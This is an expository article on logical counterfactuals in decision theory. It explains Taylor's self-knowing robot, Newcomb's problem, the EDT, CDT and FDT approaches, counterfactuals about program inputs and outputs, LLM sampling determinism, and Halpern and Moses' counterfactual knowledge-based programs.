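# Logical counterfactuals in decision theory, and conditioning on a model of a program

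## Programs, choices and the question of what would have happened

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have been true if something had been different, such as "If the road had been dry, the car would have stopped in time." A logical counterfactual is one whose supposition contradicts logic or mathematics, such as the supposition that a computer program returns a result it provably does not return. Such suppositions arise in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose among actions, when the agent is a deterministic program. The program's instructions determine which action it will take, yet choosing well seems to require knowing what the other actions would have led to.

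Jessica Taylor set out the difficulty in 2020 with a story about a robot. The robot studies physics, discovers that it is a robot, and learns that its source code is a program called "A". It believes it can take either of two actions, X or Y, and it takes X. Later it runs A on the observations it had made before deciding, and A returns X, as expected. But the robot remembers that Y had seemed possible, and it wants its present beliefs to agree with that memory, so it says it could have taken Y.

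If the robot could have taken Y, then it does so in some possible world. That world has the same laws of physics, source code and observations as the actual one, because the robot is talking about the choice it faced. The robot does whatever A returns, so in that world A returns Y on those observations. But A returns X on them in every possible world, and anyone can confirm this by working through its instructions, just as anyone can work out that 12 times 12 is 144. The imagined world therefore contains a program that returns both X and Y on the same input, when it can return only one of them.

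An ordinary "could have", by contrast, describes a world that is logically consistent but differs from the actual one. For example, if a gardener left the hose running, we can describe a world in which she turned it off without contradicting ourselves.

The same problem arises before the robot acts. It must compare X with Y, and if it is in fact going to take X, then every world in which A is its code and it takes Y contains the contradiction, whether or not the robot has noticed. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) has a compact notation for this, in which f is the agent's decision procedure and x is its situation. In fact f(x) = b, but the agent must ask what would happen if f(x) = c.

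### Programs, policies and models

A program, or source code, is a fixed set of instructions that determines an output for each input, unless it runs forever. A thermostat might run a one-line program that returns "heat" if the temperature is below 18 degrees and "off" otherwise. This program is deterministic, which means that it always returns the same output for the same input. At 17 degrees, for example, it returns "heat" every time.

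A policy is a function that maps every possible input, or history of observations, to an action. The thermostat's policy pairs each temperature with "heat" or "off", however the machine computes the answer. Another programmer could implement the same policy with a different program, such as one that first checks whether the temperature is 18 or more. Many programs can implement the same policy, but each program implements only one. This is a problem for the robot, because a policy that answers those observations with Y is not the policy of A.

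A model of a program is someone's beliefs about what the program does, which are rarely complete and may be mistaken. A tenant who has never seen the thermostat's code might be 90% sure that it returns "heat" at 17 degrees. Someone who has the full code can also be unsure, because working out the result takes effort. Few people can tell at a glance whether 347 times 289 exceeds 100,000, although arithmetic shows that it does, by 283. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that a person has not worked out, even though they follow from what the person already knows.

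### Conditionals and counterfactuals

The standard illustration of the difference between a conditional and a counterfactual is a pair of sentences about the murder of President Kennedy:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

The sentence "If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody certainly killed Kennedy. The sentence "If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false as far as anyone knows, because Oswald seems to have acted alone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains.

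One judges the conditional by treating Oswald's innocence as news and adjusting one's other beliefs to fit it, whereas judging the counterfactual requires building an altered history. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online primer, describes how to do this. One keeps the world as it was up to Oswald's decision, changes that decision, and then runs the world forward to see whether anyone shoots.

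Logicians also use a much weaker "if". The material conditional "if S then T" means "not S, or T", so it is true whenever S is false. "If Paris is in Spain, then pigs can fly" is a true material conditional because Paris is not in Spain. Once an agent knows what it will do, it cannot use material conditionals to compare actions. Given that A returns X, "if A returns Y, the robot grows rich" and "if A returns Y, the robot falls to pieces" are both true.

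It also doesn't help to add the supposition "A returns Y" to everything the robot knows and reason from there. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, a rule that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* calls the principle of explosion. *Paraconsistent Logics* traces the proof to the twelfth century. Suppose that A returns Y and also that A does not return Y. Since A returns Y, either A returns Y or pigs can fly. But A does not return Y, so pigs can fly. The same proof works for any other sentence, including one about how much money the robot gets. Paraconsistent logics give up explosion, and a reasoner who adopts one has to say which other inferences remain safe.

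Philosophers have met the same obstacle in studying language. They call a counterfactual with an impossible supposition a counterpossible; logical counterfactuals are one kind. On the most popular analysis of counterfactuals, "if S had been so, T would have been so" is true when T holds in all the possible worlds where S holds that are closest to the actual one. If S is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the sentence is true whatever T is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how odd this result is with the example "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger", which would be true on this analysis. Some philosophers accept the result and explain the oddity away. Others add impossible worlds to the analysis and must then say what makes one impossible world closer than another. The standard analysis can't help a robot work out how Y would have turned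 out, since it makes every answer true.

### Newcomb's problem and three theories of choice

Two pieces of arithmetic are enough to show how theories of choice differ. The conditional probability of T given S is the probability one would assign to T on learning that S is true:

P(T given S) = P(S and T) / P(S)

For a fair die, the probability of a six given an even number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Working out beliefs this way is called conditioning. It requires the given event to have a probability greater than zero, so it assigns no probability to a six given that the die shows a nine.

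Expected value is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $20. When outcomes matter to the agent in ways that money does not capture, decision theorists replace the dollars with a number called utility. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes expected utility as the same kind of weighted average.

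To evaluate an action, an agent needs the probability of each outcome supposing she takes that action. The theories disagree about what kind of supposition this should be. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the difference with an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill but not both. If we learn that she took the $1, we may infer that she had a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. If we instead ask what would have happened had she taken the $1 in her actual surroundings, she would have ended up $99 poorer than with the $100.

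Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, has divided theorists more than any other case. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already made her prediction and gone away. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing and left it empty otherwise.

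*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes Nozick's two arguments about the problem, both of which seem valid. If an agent takes both boxes, the predictor has most likely foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so it is better to take only the opaque box. But the money is either already in the opaque box or not, and in either case both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, so it is better to take both.

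Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the action with the highest expected value conditional on taking it. Given one-boxing, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, which makes one-boxing worth $990,000; given two-boxing, it is full with probability 0.01, which makes two-boxing worth $11,000; so a follower of EDT takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for one-boxing in their passage on EDT, but their own probabilities give $990,000.)

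Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the action whose causal effects have the highest expected value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT differs from EDT in requiring that outcomes depend causally, not just evidentially, on the agent's options. The agent's choice can't change the probability p that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is therefore worth p times $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes. A competent predictor usually expects this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent usually gets only $1,000.

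Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of the mathematical function that her decision procedure computes. The predictor bases its forecast on a representation of the same function, so when she supposes a different output, she also supposes a different forecast. She therefore calculates an expected payoff of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, and takes one.

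EDT and FDT give the same figures in this case, but a follower of EDT gets them by conditioning, whereas a follower of FDT gets them from a counterfactual. This counterfactual changes a logical fact, what a certain function returns on a certain input, whereas the one in CDT changes a physical fact, what the agent's body does. If the function returns "one box", it does so necessarily, and imagining that it returns "two boxes" means imagining what Taylor's robot imagined.

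### Whether a theory of choice needs logical counterfactuals

Some decision theorists conclude that a theory of choice needs logical counterfactuals and that the task is to find out how they work. They point to cases like Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor or a copy of the agent computes the same function as the agent does. An agent who considers only the physical effects of her action ignores this connection and ends up with less money. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) defends this position for updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that looks best given the beliefs she held before an observation and keeps to it afterwards. It argues that a satisfactory formal version of the theory seems to require a deeper understanding of logical counterfactuals, but concedes that a satisfactory method of reasoning about them may not exist and that questions about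 them may not even be meaningful.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who support FDT, call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning its main drawback relative to CDT. They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may well be a contradiction. The comparison only partly supports them, because the mathematicians do not yet know whether the conjecture is true, whereas Taylor's robot knows exactly what A returns once it has run A. Arbital also acknowledges that nobody has fully formalized how to suppose a different logical output.

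Taylor thought the search for a good account of logical counterfactuals was misguided. No one had produced one, and she thought that in a sense no one could, because anyone who reasons long enough about an incoherent world will reach a contradiction.

One way to do without logical counterfactuals is to use the robot's model of A from before it had worked out what A would return. That model left both X and Y open, so each had some probability, and the robot could ask what it would expect on learning that it had taken Y. This is ordinary conditioning, which requires a model that could turn out to be wrong but no impossible world. However, as the robot improves its model by learning more about A, the probability of Y falls. If it reaches zero, probabilities conditional on Y are undefined, because calculating them would mean dividing by zero.

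Another approach is to let the program vary. If the robot had taken Y, its source code would not have been A, and there is no contradiction in a world where a different program returns Y. Taylor favours this answer by the end of her argument, though she accepts that it does not settle which other program the robot should imagine itself to have.

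## Deciding what is supposed to be different: the input, the output, the code or one's belief

The robot ran into a contradiction because it supposed that the same program, given the same observations, would act differently. Many similar-sounding questions involve no contradiction, because the person asking means to change something else. It helps to decide what is supposed to be different before choosing a method for answering.

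Suppose a small program, A, steers a delivery cart. At each junction the cart reads a number n from a sign and runs A(n), which returns "left" if n is even and "right" if n is odd. At one junction the sign showed 3, and A returned "right". Someone looking back on this run might ask any of four questions.

She might ask what A returns on 4. The answer is "left", because 4 is even. This is an ordinary fact about the program even though nobody has ever run A on 4, just as 4,012 was even before anyone divided it by two. She could also ask the counterfactual question, "What would A have returned if the sign had shown 4?" The answer would be the same. The sign showing a different number is an ordinary possibility.

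She might ask what would have followed if A had returned "left" on 3. This question keeps the code and the input and changes only the output. Since A returns "left" only on even numbers, the supposition implies that 3 is even, which is a contradiction.

She might ask what would have happened if the cart had been running a different program. The depot could have loaded a program B that returns "left" on odd numbers, including 3. This supposition is consistent, but she still has to say which other program she means.

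Finally, she might wonder whether she has misread A. Perhaps she skimmed the code and is 95% sure that odd numbers give "right", but thinks there is a 5% chance that she has swapped the two directions. Here A stays as it is, and the question is what she should believe about it.

English grammar partly indicates which question someone is asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that after saying Bob never danced, one can't comfortably add "If Bob danced, Leland danced", but one can add "If Bob had danced, Leland would have danced". Similarly, "If A returned 'left' on 3, I misread the code" makes sense only from someone who is still unsure what A returned, while "If A had returned 'left' on 3" sounds fine even from someone who has just watched A return "right". But that supposition is contradictory, so the fact that a sentence sounds natural is no evidence that the question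 is consistent.

### A test for consistency

A more reliable way to sort these questions is to write down the situation that the speaker wants to consider:

1. Write down the code, the input and the output in the supposed situation, and mark as "open" anything that the speaker has not fixed.
2. If nothing is open, work out what the code returns on that input. The supposition is consistent if the result matches the supposed output and contradictory if it does not.
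3. If something is open, look for a way of filling it in that makes all three fit. The supposition is consistent if there is one.
4. If the question is about someone's beliefs, let the code be anything that the person has not ruled out, and ask whether some such code fits.

| Question | Code | Input | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does A return on 4? | A | 4 | open | Consistent; the output is "left" |
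| What if A had returned "left" on 3? | A | 3 | "left" | Contradictory |
| What if A had returned "left" this morning? | A | open | "left" | Consistent; any even number fits |
| What if A had returned "up"? | A | open | "up" | Contradictory; no number fits |
| What if another program had returned "left" on 3? | open | 3 | "left" | Consistent; B fits |
| What if I have misread A, and it returns "left" on 3? | anything I have not ruled out | 3 | "left" | Consistent with what I know |

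The question "What if A had returned 'left' this morning?" often causes confusion. It makes sense if the speaker allows the sign to have shown another number, but it is contradictory if she assumes the sign still showed 3. Two people can argue about it for a long time without noticing that only one of them is holding the input fixed.

The test applies to the mathematical question of what the program returns, not the physical question of what the cart does. If a loose wire had reversed the steering, the cart would have turned left even though A(3) was "right". So "What if the cart had turned left?" is a consistent question about a machine that fails to carry out its program's instruction, as long as the speaker doesn't also assume that the machine worked properly.

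If the result is "contradictory", the usual analysis of counterfactuals doesn't help, because it counts as true that the cart would have arrived early if A(3) had been "left", and also that it would have arrived late. Getting a useful answer requires either rephrasing the question or finding a special account of impossible suppositions.

### The dispute over inputs

Some readers who replied to Taylor's essay thought she had made a harmless kind of question look paradoxical. One objected that source code does not determine a result by itself, because a program also needs an input. On this view, asking what a program would return means asking what it would return for some input, and anyone can answer by reasoning through the code, even if they later run the program on a different input.

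Another reader similarly argued that people constantly work out how a program would respond to inputs it has never received. The situation they imagine differs from what happened but is internally consistent. A contradiction appears only if they mix the imagined situation with their beliefs about the actual one, and people avoid this by keeping hypothetical reasoning separate.

Both readers are right about the sign that might have shown 4, but Taylor's robot was asking about a different action on the observations it actually had, so the input was fixed. Keeping the reasoning separate does not remove the contradiction either. Even if we consider only the code of A, the input 3 and the output "left", we can still work out from the code that A returns "right" on 3. As Taylor answered in the discussion, nobody has to observe what A returns, because it follows from logic.

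Changing the input would also answer the wrong question. Suppose the left-hand road at junction 3 is a shortcut, and the cart's owner wants to know how many minutes a left turn there would have saved. Telling her that A returns "left" at junction 4 doesn't help, because the roads there are different.

The reader who raised the point about inputs allowed an exception in a footnote, for anyone who defines source code to include the inputs. A programmer could write the number 3 into A and get a program that takes no input and always returns "right". There would then be no other input to suppose, and any different output would contradict the code. "What if the sign had shown 4?" would become a question about a different program, with 4 written into it. But this redefinition only changes where one records the number, since the program still returns "left" with 4 and "right" with 3.

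Taylor's critic also objected that she had assumed a great deal: that the agent is deterministic, that it knows its own code perfectly, and that it must consider each hypothetical situation in full detail. She replied that the case for logical counterfactuals is strongest under these conditions, and that if the agent isn't deterministic or doesn't know its code, there is no obvious reason to consider impossible worlds. The critic answered that people have plenty of reasons to consider hypothetical situations and usually don't know how possible they are.

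That is true of people with partial knowledge, but their question is about belief, and any answer depends on a model of the program that may be wrong. The point does not help a robot that has already worked out what A returns. The objections show that most questions about what a program would have done need no impossible worlds, but they do not resolve Taylor's contradiction for the question she posed, in which the code and the input are both fixed.

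Determinism matters here because a program that really chose at random could have returned something else on the same input. This has practical consequences for large language models, programs that respond to a typed prompt with text, because users can set a "temperature" that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, observes that at a temperature of zero a model is, at least approximately, a function from prompts to outputs. If a user asked a model at that setting for its favourite colour and wonders what it would have said about its favourite food, she can ask it about food now, and Beckers says that everyone agrees on this.

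Researchers disagree about what to do at higher temperatures, where the model draws each piece of text at random from weighted options. Beckers proposes running the model on the other prompt, as before, several times if necessary, and taking the spread of answers as the probabilities of what it would have said. On this view, the original run gives no information about what the model would have returned on any other prompt. Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. instead use a method that favours outputs close to the original one and requires access to the model's sampling procedure. Beckers accepts that their method is useful for some purposes, but not for explaining an output, which involves looking for a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different answer.

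The random choices usually come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic routine whose results depend on a starting number. If the starting number counts as part of the input, a different output on the same input is as contradictory as A returning "left" on 3. If we treat the choices as truly random, as Beckers prefers, the model could have produced a different output. Anyone asking what a language model would have said therefore has to decide whether to hold the starting number fixed.

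### Inputs that the program never received

Questions about other inputs are consistent but not always easy to answer. Suppose the cart used a program that returns "left" if the nth decimal digit of pi is even and "right" if it is odd. The program has a definite output when n is a one followed by a hundred zeros, but nobody could carry out the computation. A person who has to bet on the result can only assign probabilities, so in practice she faces a question about belief, even though she has read the code correctly.

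A program may have no output on some inputs. Suppose a program subtracts 2 from n until it reaches exactly 0, and then returns "left". It returns "left" on 4, but on 3 it passes through 1, −1 and −3 and never stops, so the question "What would this program have returned on 3?" has no answer. It is easy to see that this program never stops on 3, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The consistency test can therefore leave a question unresolved, and a supposition may be contradictory even though nobody can show it.

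Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, raised a more philosophical difficulty in the discussion of Taylor's essay. Decision theorists often write A(obs) for the action that agent A takes on the observation obs. Demski argued that anyone who describes an agent as a function in this way accepts that there are facts about what it would do on observations it never makes, because a function has a value for every possible observation. This is awkward for a counterfactual nonrealist, who holds that there is no fact about what would have happened under an untaken action, only the agent's uncertainty before it acts.

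He illustrated the point with a predictor who tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for money. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent, but only if she would have handed over money on tails. The coin has landed heads and the agent is waiting to learn whether she will be paid. There are three ways to express the claim that she pays on tails:

- The material conditional "if the coin landed tails, she pays" is automatically true, because the coin did not land tails.
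- The probability that she pays given tails is undefined, because tails now has a probability of zero.
- The equation A(tails) = "pay" can still be either true or false.

Demski counts a claim as a real counterfactual if it can be true or false whether or not its condition holds. Only the equation meets this standard. A nonrealist can say that the predictor computes something and pays accordingly, but not that there is a correct answer for it to compute.

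Taylor replied that when the observation is something the agent senses, such as a coin, the equation states a logical fact rather than a logical counterfactual. She was trying to avoid only logical counterfactuals, and Demski seemed to accept the clarification.

The cart example supports both of them. "A(4) = left" is true although the sign showed 3, so anyone who describes the cart by its program accepts a fact about an input it never received. But that fact is arithmetic and involves nothing impossible. A nonrealist can accept it by limiting nonrealism to untaken actions on the actual input, such as a left turn at junction 3. Demski's argument is stronger when nobody has code to inspect. It is a substantial assumption that there is a fact about which way a commuter would have turned for every sign she might have seen on her way to work.

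### A program that has to consider not acting

Some programs have to answer a counterfactual question about their own behaviour to decide what to do. Halpern and Moses (2004), in *Using counterfactuals in knowledge-based programming*, study a simple example in which a sender has one bit to communicate to a receiver. In each round, the sender either sends the bit or does nothing.

Suppose the line between the sender and the receiver delivers every message after exactly five rounds. A sender that repeats the bit until it gets an acknowledgement will send it ten times, because the first message and its acknowledgement each take five rounds to arrive. A sender that stops as soon as it knows the bit has arrived will send it five times. Both are wasteful, since a single message is certain to get through.

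No sender can follow the obvious improvement, which is to do nothing if it knows that the receiver will eventually get the bit, and to send the bit otherwise. If the sender sends the bit in any round, it knows that the bit will arrive, so it should not have sent it. If it never sends the bit, the bit never arrives, so it should have sent it. The mistake is easy to miss. The instruction appeared in a draft of a textbook that Halpern and Moses wrote with two colleagues, and they did not notice the problem for several months.

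The designer meant that the sender should stop once the bit will arrive even if it sends nothing more. Suppose she writes this with a material conditional, so that the sender does nothing if it knows that "either I send now, or the receiver will eventually get the bit". This version is also impossible to follow. A sender that is about to send knows that the first half is true, so the whole statement is true and it should do nothing. A sender that never sends knows that both halves are false, so it should send.

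Both versions fail because of how this branch of computer science defines knowledge. A run is a complete history of one possible execution. A process knows a fact if the fact holds whenever the process is in its present state, in every run its program allows. If the sender's program requires it to send a message in its present state, it sends the message in every run where it reaches that state. There is no run in which it does nothing in that state, so the runs can't be used to determine whether its message is necessary.

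The solution is to consider a larger set of runs, including every run that some program could produce over the same line. To find out what would happen if the sender did nothing now, one looks at runs that are identical to the actual one up to the present, but in which the sender does nothing in the next round and everyone follows their actual programs from then on. If the bit arrives in all of the closest such runs, the sender can safely do nothing.

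In the larger set of runs, the sender no longer knows that it will follow its program, because in some of them it doesn't. Halpern and Moses therefore replace knowledge with belief. They give rank 0 to the runs that follow the actual programs and a higher rank to all others, and they define what a process believes as whatever holds in all the lowest-ranked runs compatible with its state. As long as every process follows its program, each believes exactly what it knew under the old definition.

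The instruction is now to do nothing if the sender believes that the receiver would eventually get the bit if the sender did nothing, and to send otherwise. Suppose the sender's program is to send at time 0 and at no other time. If it did nothing at time 0, it would never send and the bit would never arrive, so the instruction is to send. One round later the message is on its way, so the instruction is to do nothing. The sender's behaviour agrees with the instruction throughout. Halpern and Moses prove that if the line eventually delivers every message, a sender that satisfies the instruction sends at most one message in any run.

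This analysis also shows that a complete record of what a program does may not settle what it would have done. Compare two senders:

- The clock sender sends the bit if the time is 0.
- The counting sender sends the bit if it has sent no messages so far.

The clock sender and the counting sender each send one message in the first round and then stop, so their runs are the same. But if they had been prevented from sending in the first round, the clock sender would have stayed silent forever, while the counting sender would have sent the bit in the second round. By the rule of Halpern and Moses, the clock sender's message is necessary and the counting sender's is not, because the counting sender would have sent the bit later. The counting sender therefore violates the instruction, although it behaves exactly like a sender that obeys it.

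The two programs differ in what they would do in a state that neither ever reaches, where the time is 1 and the number of messages is still 0. One has to read the code to find this difference, just as one has to read A to learn what it returns on 4.

The same thing happens on a worse line, which may lose any finite number of messages but always lets one through if the sender keeps sending forever. A sender that sends in every round could skip any one round without harm, so under the instruction it would never send. Halpern and Moses compare this to putting off the dishes for one more day, every day. They replace this sender with one that sends at time 0 and afterwards only if it also sent in the previous round. The new sender also sends in every round, but if it ever skipped one, it would never send again. Every message is therefore necessary, and the sender satisfies the instruction.

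Supposing that the clock sender's program returns "do nothing" at time 0 would fail the consistency test. Halpern and Moses instead suppose that the sender does nothing although its program instructs it to send, as in the case of the cart with the loose wire. This supposition is consistent, but they still had to choose which altered run counts as closest. They write that the philosophical literature gives no guidance on this choice, and they describe their work as a proof of concept.

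*Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs* takes the same approach to games, in which the closest run is one where a single player departs from her plan at one point and the others keep to theirs. This approach matters in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent's program takes one box, and the predictor, having foreseen this, has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. In the closest run where she takes both boxes, everything before her choice is the same, so the opaque box is still full and she leaves with $1,001,000. A follower of CDT reasons this way, whereas a follower of FDT needs the contradictory supposition.

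## Keeping the code fixed and supposing a different output

We can avoid the contradiction by supposing that the delivery cart disobeyed its program and turned left at junction 3. Supporters of logical counterfactuals think this leads to bad decisions when something else runs the same program. Their simplest example is a game between two copies of a program.

### Two copies of one program

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and they cannot communicate. Suppose that both players are copies of one deterministic program, that both receive the same input, and that both know this. Each player tries only to win as much as possible for itself. With the payoffs in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, one of the copies, the agent, wins these amounts:

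| | The other copy cooperates | The other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | $2 | $0 |
| The agent defects | $3 | $1 |

Suppose the agent imagines changing only its own physical act. The other copy is in a separate room, so its act has some fixed probability p of being "cooperate". Cooperating is then worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Defecting is worth a dollar more whatever p is, so the agent defects. The other copy makes the same calculation, and each wins $1.

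The agent can instead imagine changing the output of the function that both copies compute. If the function returns "cooperate", both cooperate and the agent wins $2. If it returns "defect", both defect and the agent wins $1. Both copies therefore cooperate.

Many decision theorists, including Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis and James Joyce, hold that defecting is rational even against a perfect copy, because it pays better whatever the copy does. Their opponents answer that the agent can never win the $3, since one copy cannot defect while the other cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the argument for defecting to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. A broken calculator could show 3159, but an agent choosing between actions is not usually asking what would happen if it malfunctioned.

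The case for defecting also depends on when the agent considers the matter. Suppose a CDT agent learns that it is about to be copied and that it can rewrite its own program first. CDT recommends rewriting the program to cooperate, because both copies will then cooperate. If the agent gets the same opportunity just after the copying, CDT recommends against it, because rewriting one copy has no effect on the other. The agent's preferences and the game are the same in both cases. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* takes this as evidence that CDT uses the wrong counterfactuals.

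Yudkowsky and Soares add a case based on an old story, in which a man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death predicts people perfectly and will be wherever the man is. The man can stay or spend $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and he values survival at $1,000,000. If he follows CDT, he treats Death's location as independent of his choice. While he expects to stay, he thinks Death will be in Damascus, so fleeing looks better, but once he expects to flee, staying looks better.

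Someone then offers to sell him a truly random coin for $1. Death cannot predict the coin, so letting it decide where he goes would give him a 50% chance of surviving. He refuses because he calculates that the toss is worth the average of staying and fleeing, and the better of the two is always worth at least that much. A follower of FDT supposes that Death's destination changes with the decision, so he expects to die whichever city he chooses, and he buys the coin.

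Defenders of CDT often reply that problems involving predictors are unfair because they punish rational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds only to what people do, not to how they decide. Neither side can settle this by pointing to the winnings, since they disagree about whether the richer agent is more rational. The coin is harder for defenders of CDT to explain away, because the man himself believes he will die without it.

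### Setting the output by hand

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe how an agent could use a diagram to suppose a different output. (In their other attempt, the agent searches for formal proofs about what each action leads to.) They adapt the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method for reasoning about causes. Each node in his diagrams stands for something that can vary, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first helps to determine the second. To find the effects of an action, one removes the arrows that lead into its node, sets the node to that action, and recalculates every node that can be reached from it by following the arrows.

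Soares and Fallenstein add a node for the output of the agent's program. In the game between copies, the method works as follows:

1. Draw nodes for the function's output, the agent's act, the other copy's act and the agent's winnings.
2. Draw an arrow from the output to each act, and from each act to the winnings.
3. Cut any arrows that lead into the output, and set the output to "cooperate".
4. Follow the remaining arrows. Both acts become "cooperate" and the winnings become $2.
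5. Set the output to "defect" and follow the arrows again. Both acts become "defect" and the winnings become $1.
6. Choose "cooperate", because $2 is more than $1.

A follower of CDT instead sets the node for the agent's act. This cuts the arrow from the output to that act, so nothing changes for the other copy, and the values are 2p and 2p + 1.

The method also works for imperfect copies. Suppose the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. One adds a node for this randomness, with an arrow to the opponent's act. Setting the output to "cooperate" gives the agent 0.8 times $2, or $1.60. Setting it to "defect" gives 0.8 times $1 plus 0.2 times $3, or $1.40. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the opponent matches the agent more than 75% of the time.

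Yudkowsky and Soares state FDT as a formula:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V given do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

P is the agent's beliefs as probabilities, G is the diagram, and x is what the agent has observed. V is the value of the outcome and E is its expected value. The term "do" means cutting the arrows into a node and setting its value directly, and "argmaxₐ" means choosing the action a with the highest expected value. FDT appears on both sides of the definition, but on the right, in quotation marks, it only labels a node in the agent's model. The agent can use this label without knowing what the output will be, so the definition is not circular.

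CDT and EDT can be written in the same form. A CDT agent maximizes E(V given do(Act = a) and Obs = x), where Obs is the observation. An EDT agent maximizes E(V given Act = a and Obs = x), which is ordinary conditioning. An FDT agent uses the observation only to determine which node to set, namely the function's output on that observation, and does not condition on the observation.

This difference matters in a blackmail problem that Yudkowsky and Soares use to argue against EDT. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter. The predictor sends the letter if there are no termites and she would pay, or if there are termites and she would not pay. The letter explains all this and asks for the $1,000.

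Given that the letter has arrived and she pays, there are no termites and she loses $1,000. Given that it has arrived and she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. A follower of EDT therefore pays, although paying doesn't affect whether there are termites.

In the diagram for FDT, arrows lead from the output to her act and to the sending of the letter, but none leads to the termites. Suppose the probability of termites is 1%. If she sets the output to "refuse", her expected loss is 1% of $1,000,000, or $10,000. Setting it to "pay" leaves that loss unchanged and adds a 99% chance that she gets the letter and loses $1,000, for a total expected loss of $10,990. She therefore refuses, as a follower of CDT would, although FDT agrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem.

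The supposition of a different output is contradictory, but none of these calculations runs into a contradiction, because the diagram leaves out the code. It has a node that can be set to "cooperate" or "defect", but it doesn't include the steps the program takes to reach one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the resulting scenarios as tools for choosing, like notes on scratch paper, and not as descriptions of possible worlds. But the calculation is reliable only if the arrows are in the right places, and someone has to decide where to put them.

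### Which other facts change with the output

Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma are two simple programs, and an organizer shows both the number 6. The dividing program divides the number by 2 and returns "cooperate" if the remainder is 0 and "defect" if it is 1. The last-digit program returns "cooperate" if the last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and "defect" otherwise. Both cooperate, and each wins $2. The owner of the dividing program wonders whether the program would have won more by returning "defect".

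Whether she regrets the cooperation depends on how she draws the diagram. If she draws a separate node for each program, setting the dividing program's node to "defect" leaves the other at "cooperate", and the dividing program wins $3. If she draws a single node for both, they both defect and the dividing program wins $1.

The single node seems right because the two programs can never disagree. A whole number is even exactly when its last digit is even. But she needs a general rule for when two programs share a node. One possible rule is that they share a node if they have the same policy, and so give the same output on every input.

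Now suppose the opponent is a near copy of the dividing program, with one extra line that makes it return "defect" on 1,000,000. Its policy is different, so under this rule it gets its own node and would still have cooperated on 6. Yet on 6 it carries out the same division as the original, and it is hard to see how one division could have come out differently without the other.

She could loosen the rule so that programs share a node whenever they return the same output on the current input. The node would then include the near copy, but also a program that ignores the number and always returns "cooperate". Nobody would expect that program to have defected if the dividing program had. Requiring the programs to carry out the same steps on the current input would exclude the program that always cooperates, but it would also exclude the last-digit program.

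| Opponent | Same policy? | Same output on 6? | Essentially the same steps on 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-digit program | Yes | Yes | No |
| Near copy of the dividing program | No | Yes | Yes |
| Program that always cooperates | No | Yes | No |

She might accept either the same policy or the same steps, which gives the expected answer for all three opponents. But this rule fails for a near copy of the last-digit program, because the copy has a different policy and takes different steps.

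Even the rule about policies is impossible to apply in general. For any program Q, we can write a new program that, on input n, runs Q for n steps and then gives the dividing program's answer on n if Q is still running, or the opposite answer if Q has stopped. The new program has the same policy as the dividing program exactly when Q never stops. A general method for recognizing that policy would therefore let us determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

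Soares and Fallenstein raise several of these difficulties. They ask how an agent could recognize its own algorithm in an opponent's code if that code is in another programming language or has been deliberately obscured. They also ask what happens to programs that never refer to the agent's algorithm but whose behaviour correlates with it, such as an opponent that relies on a rough model of the agent. A full answer would have to specify which laws of logic fail if we suppose that a program returns something it does not, and how that failure affects other logical facts.

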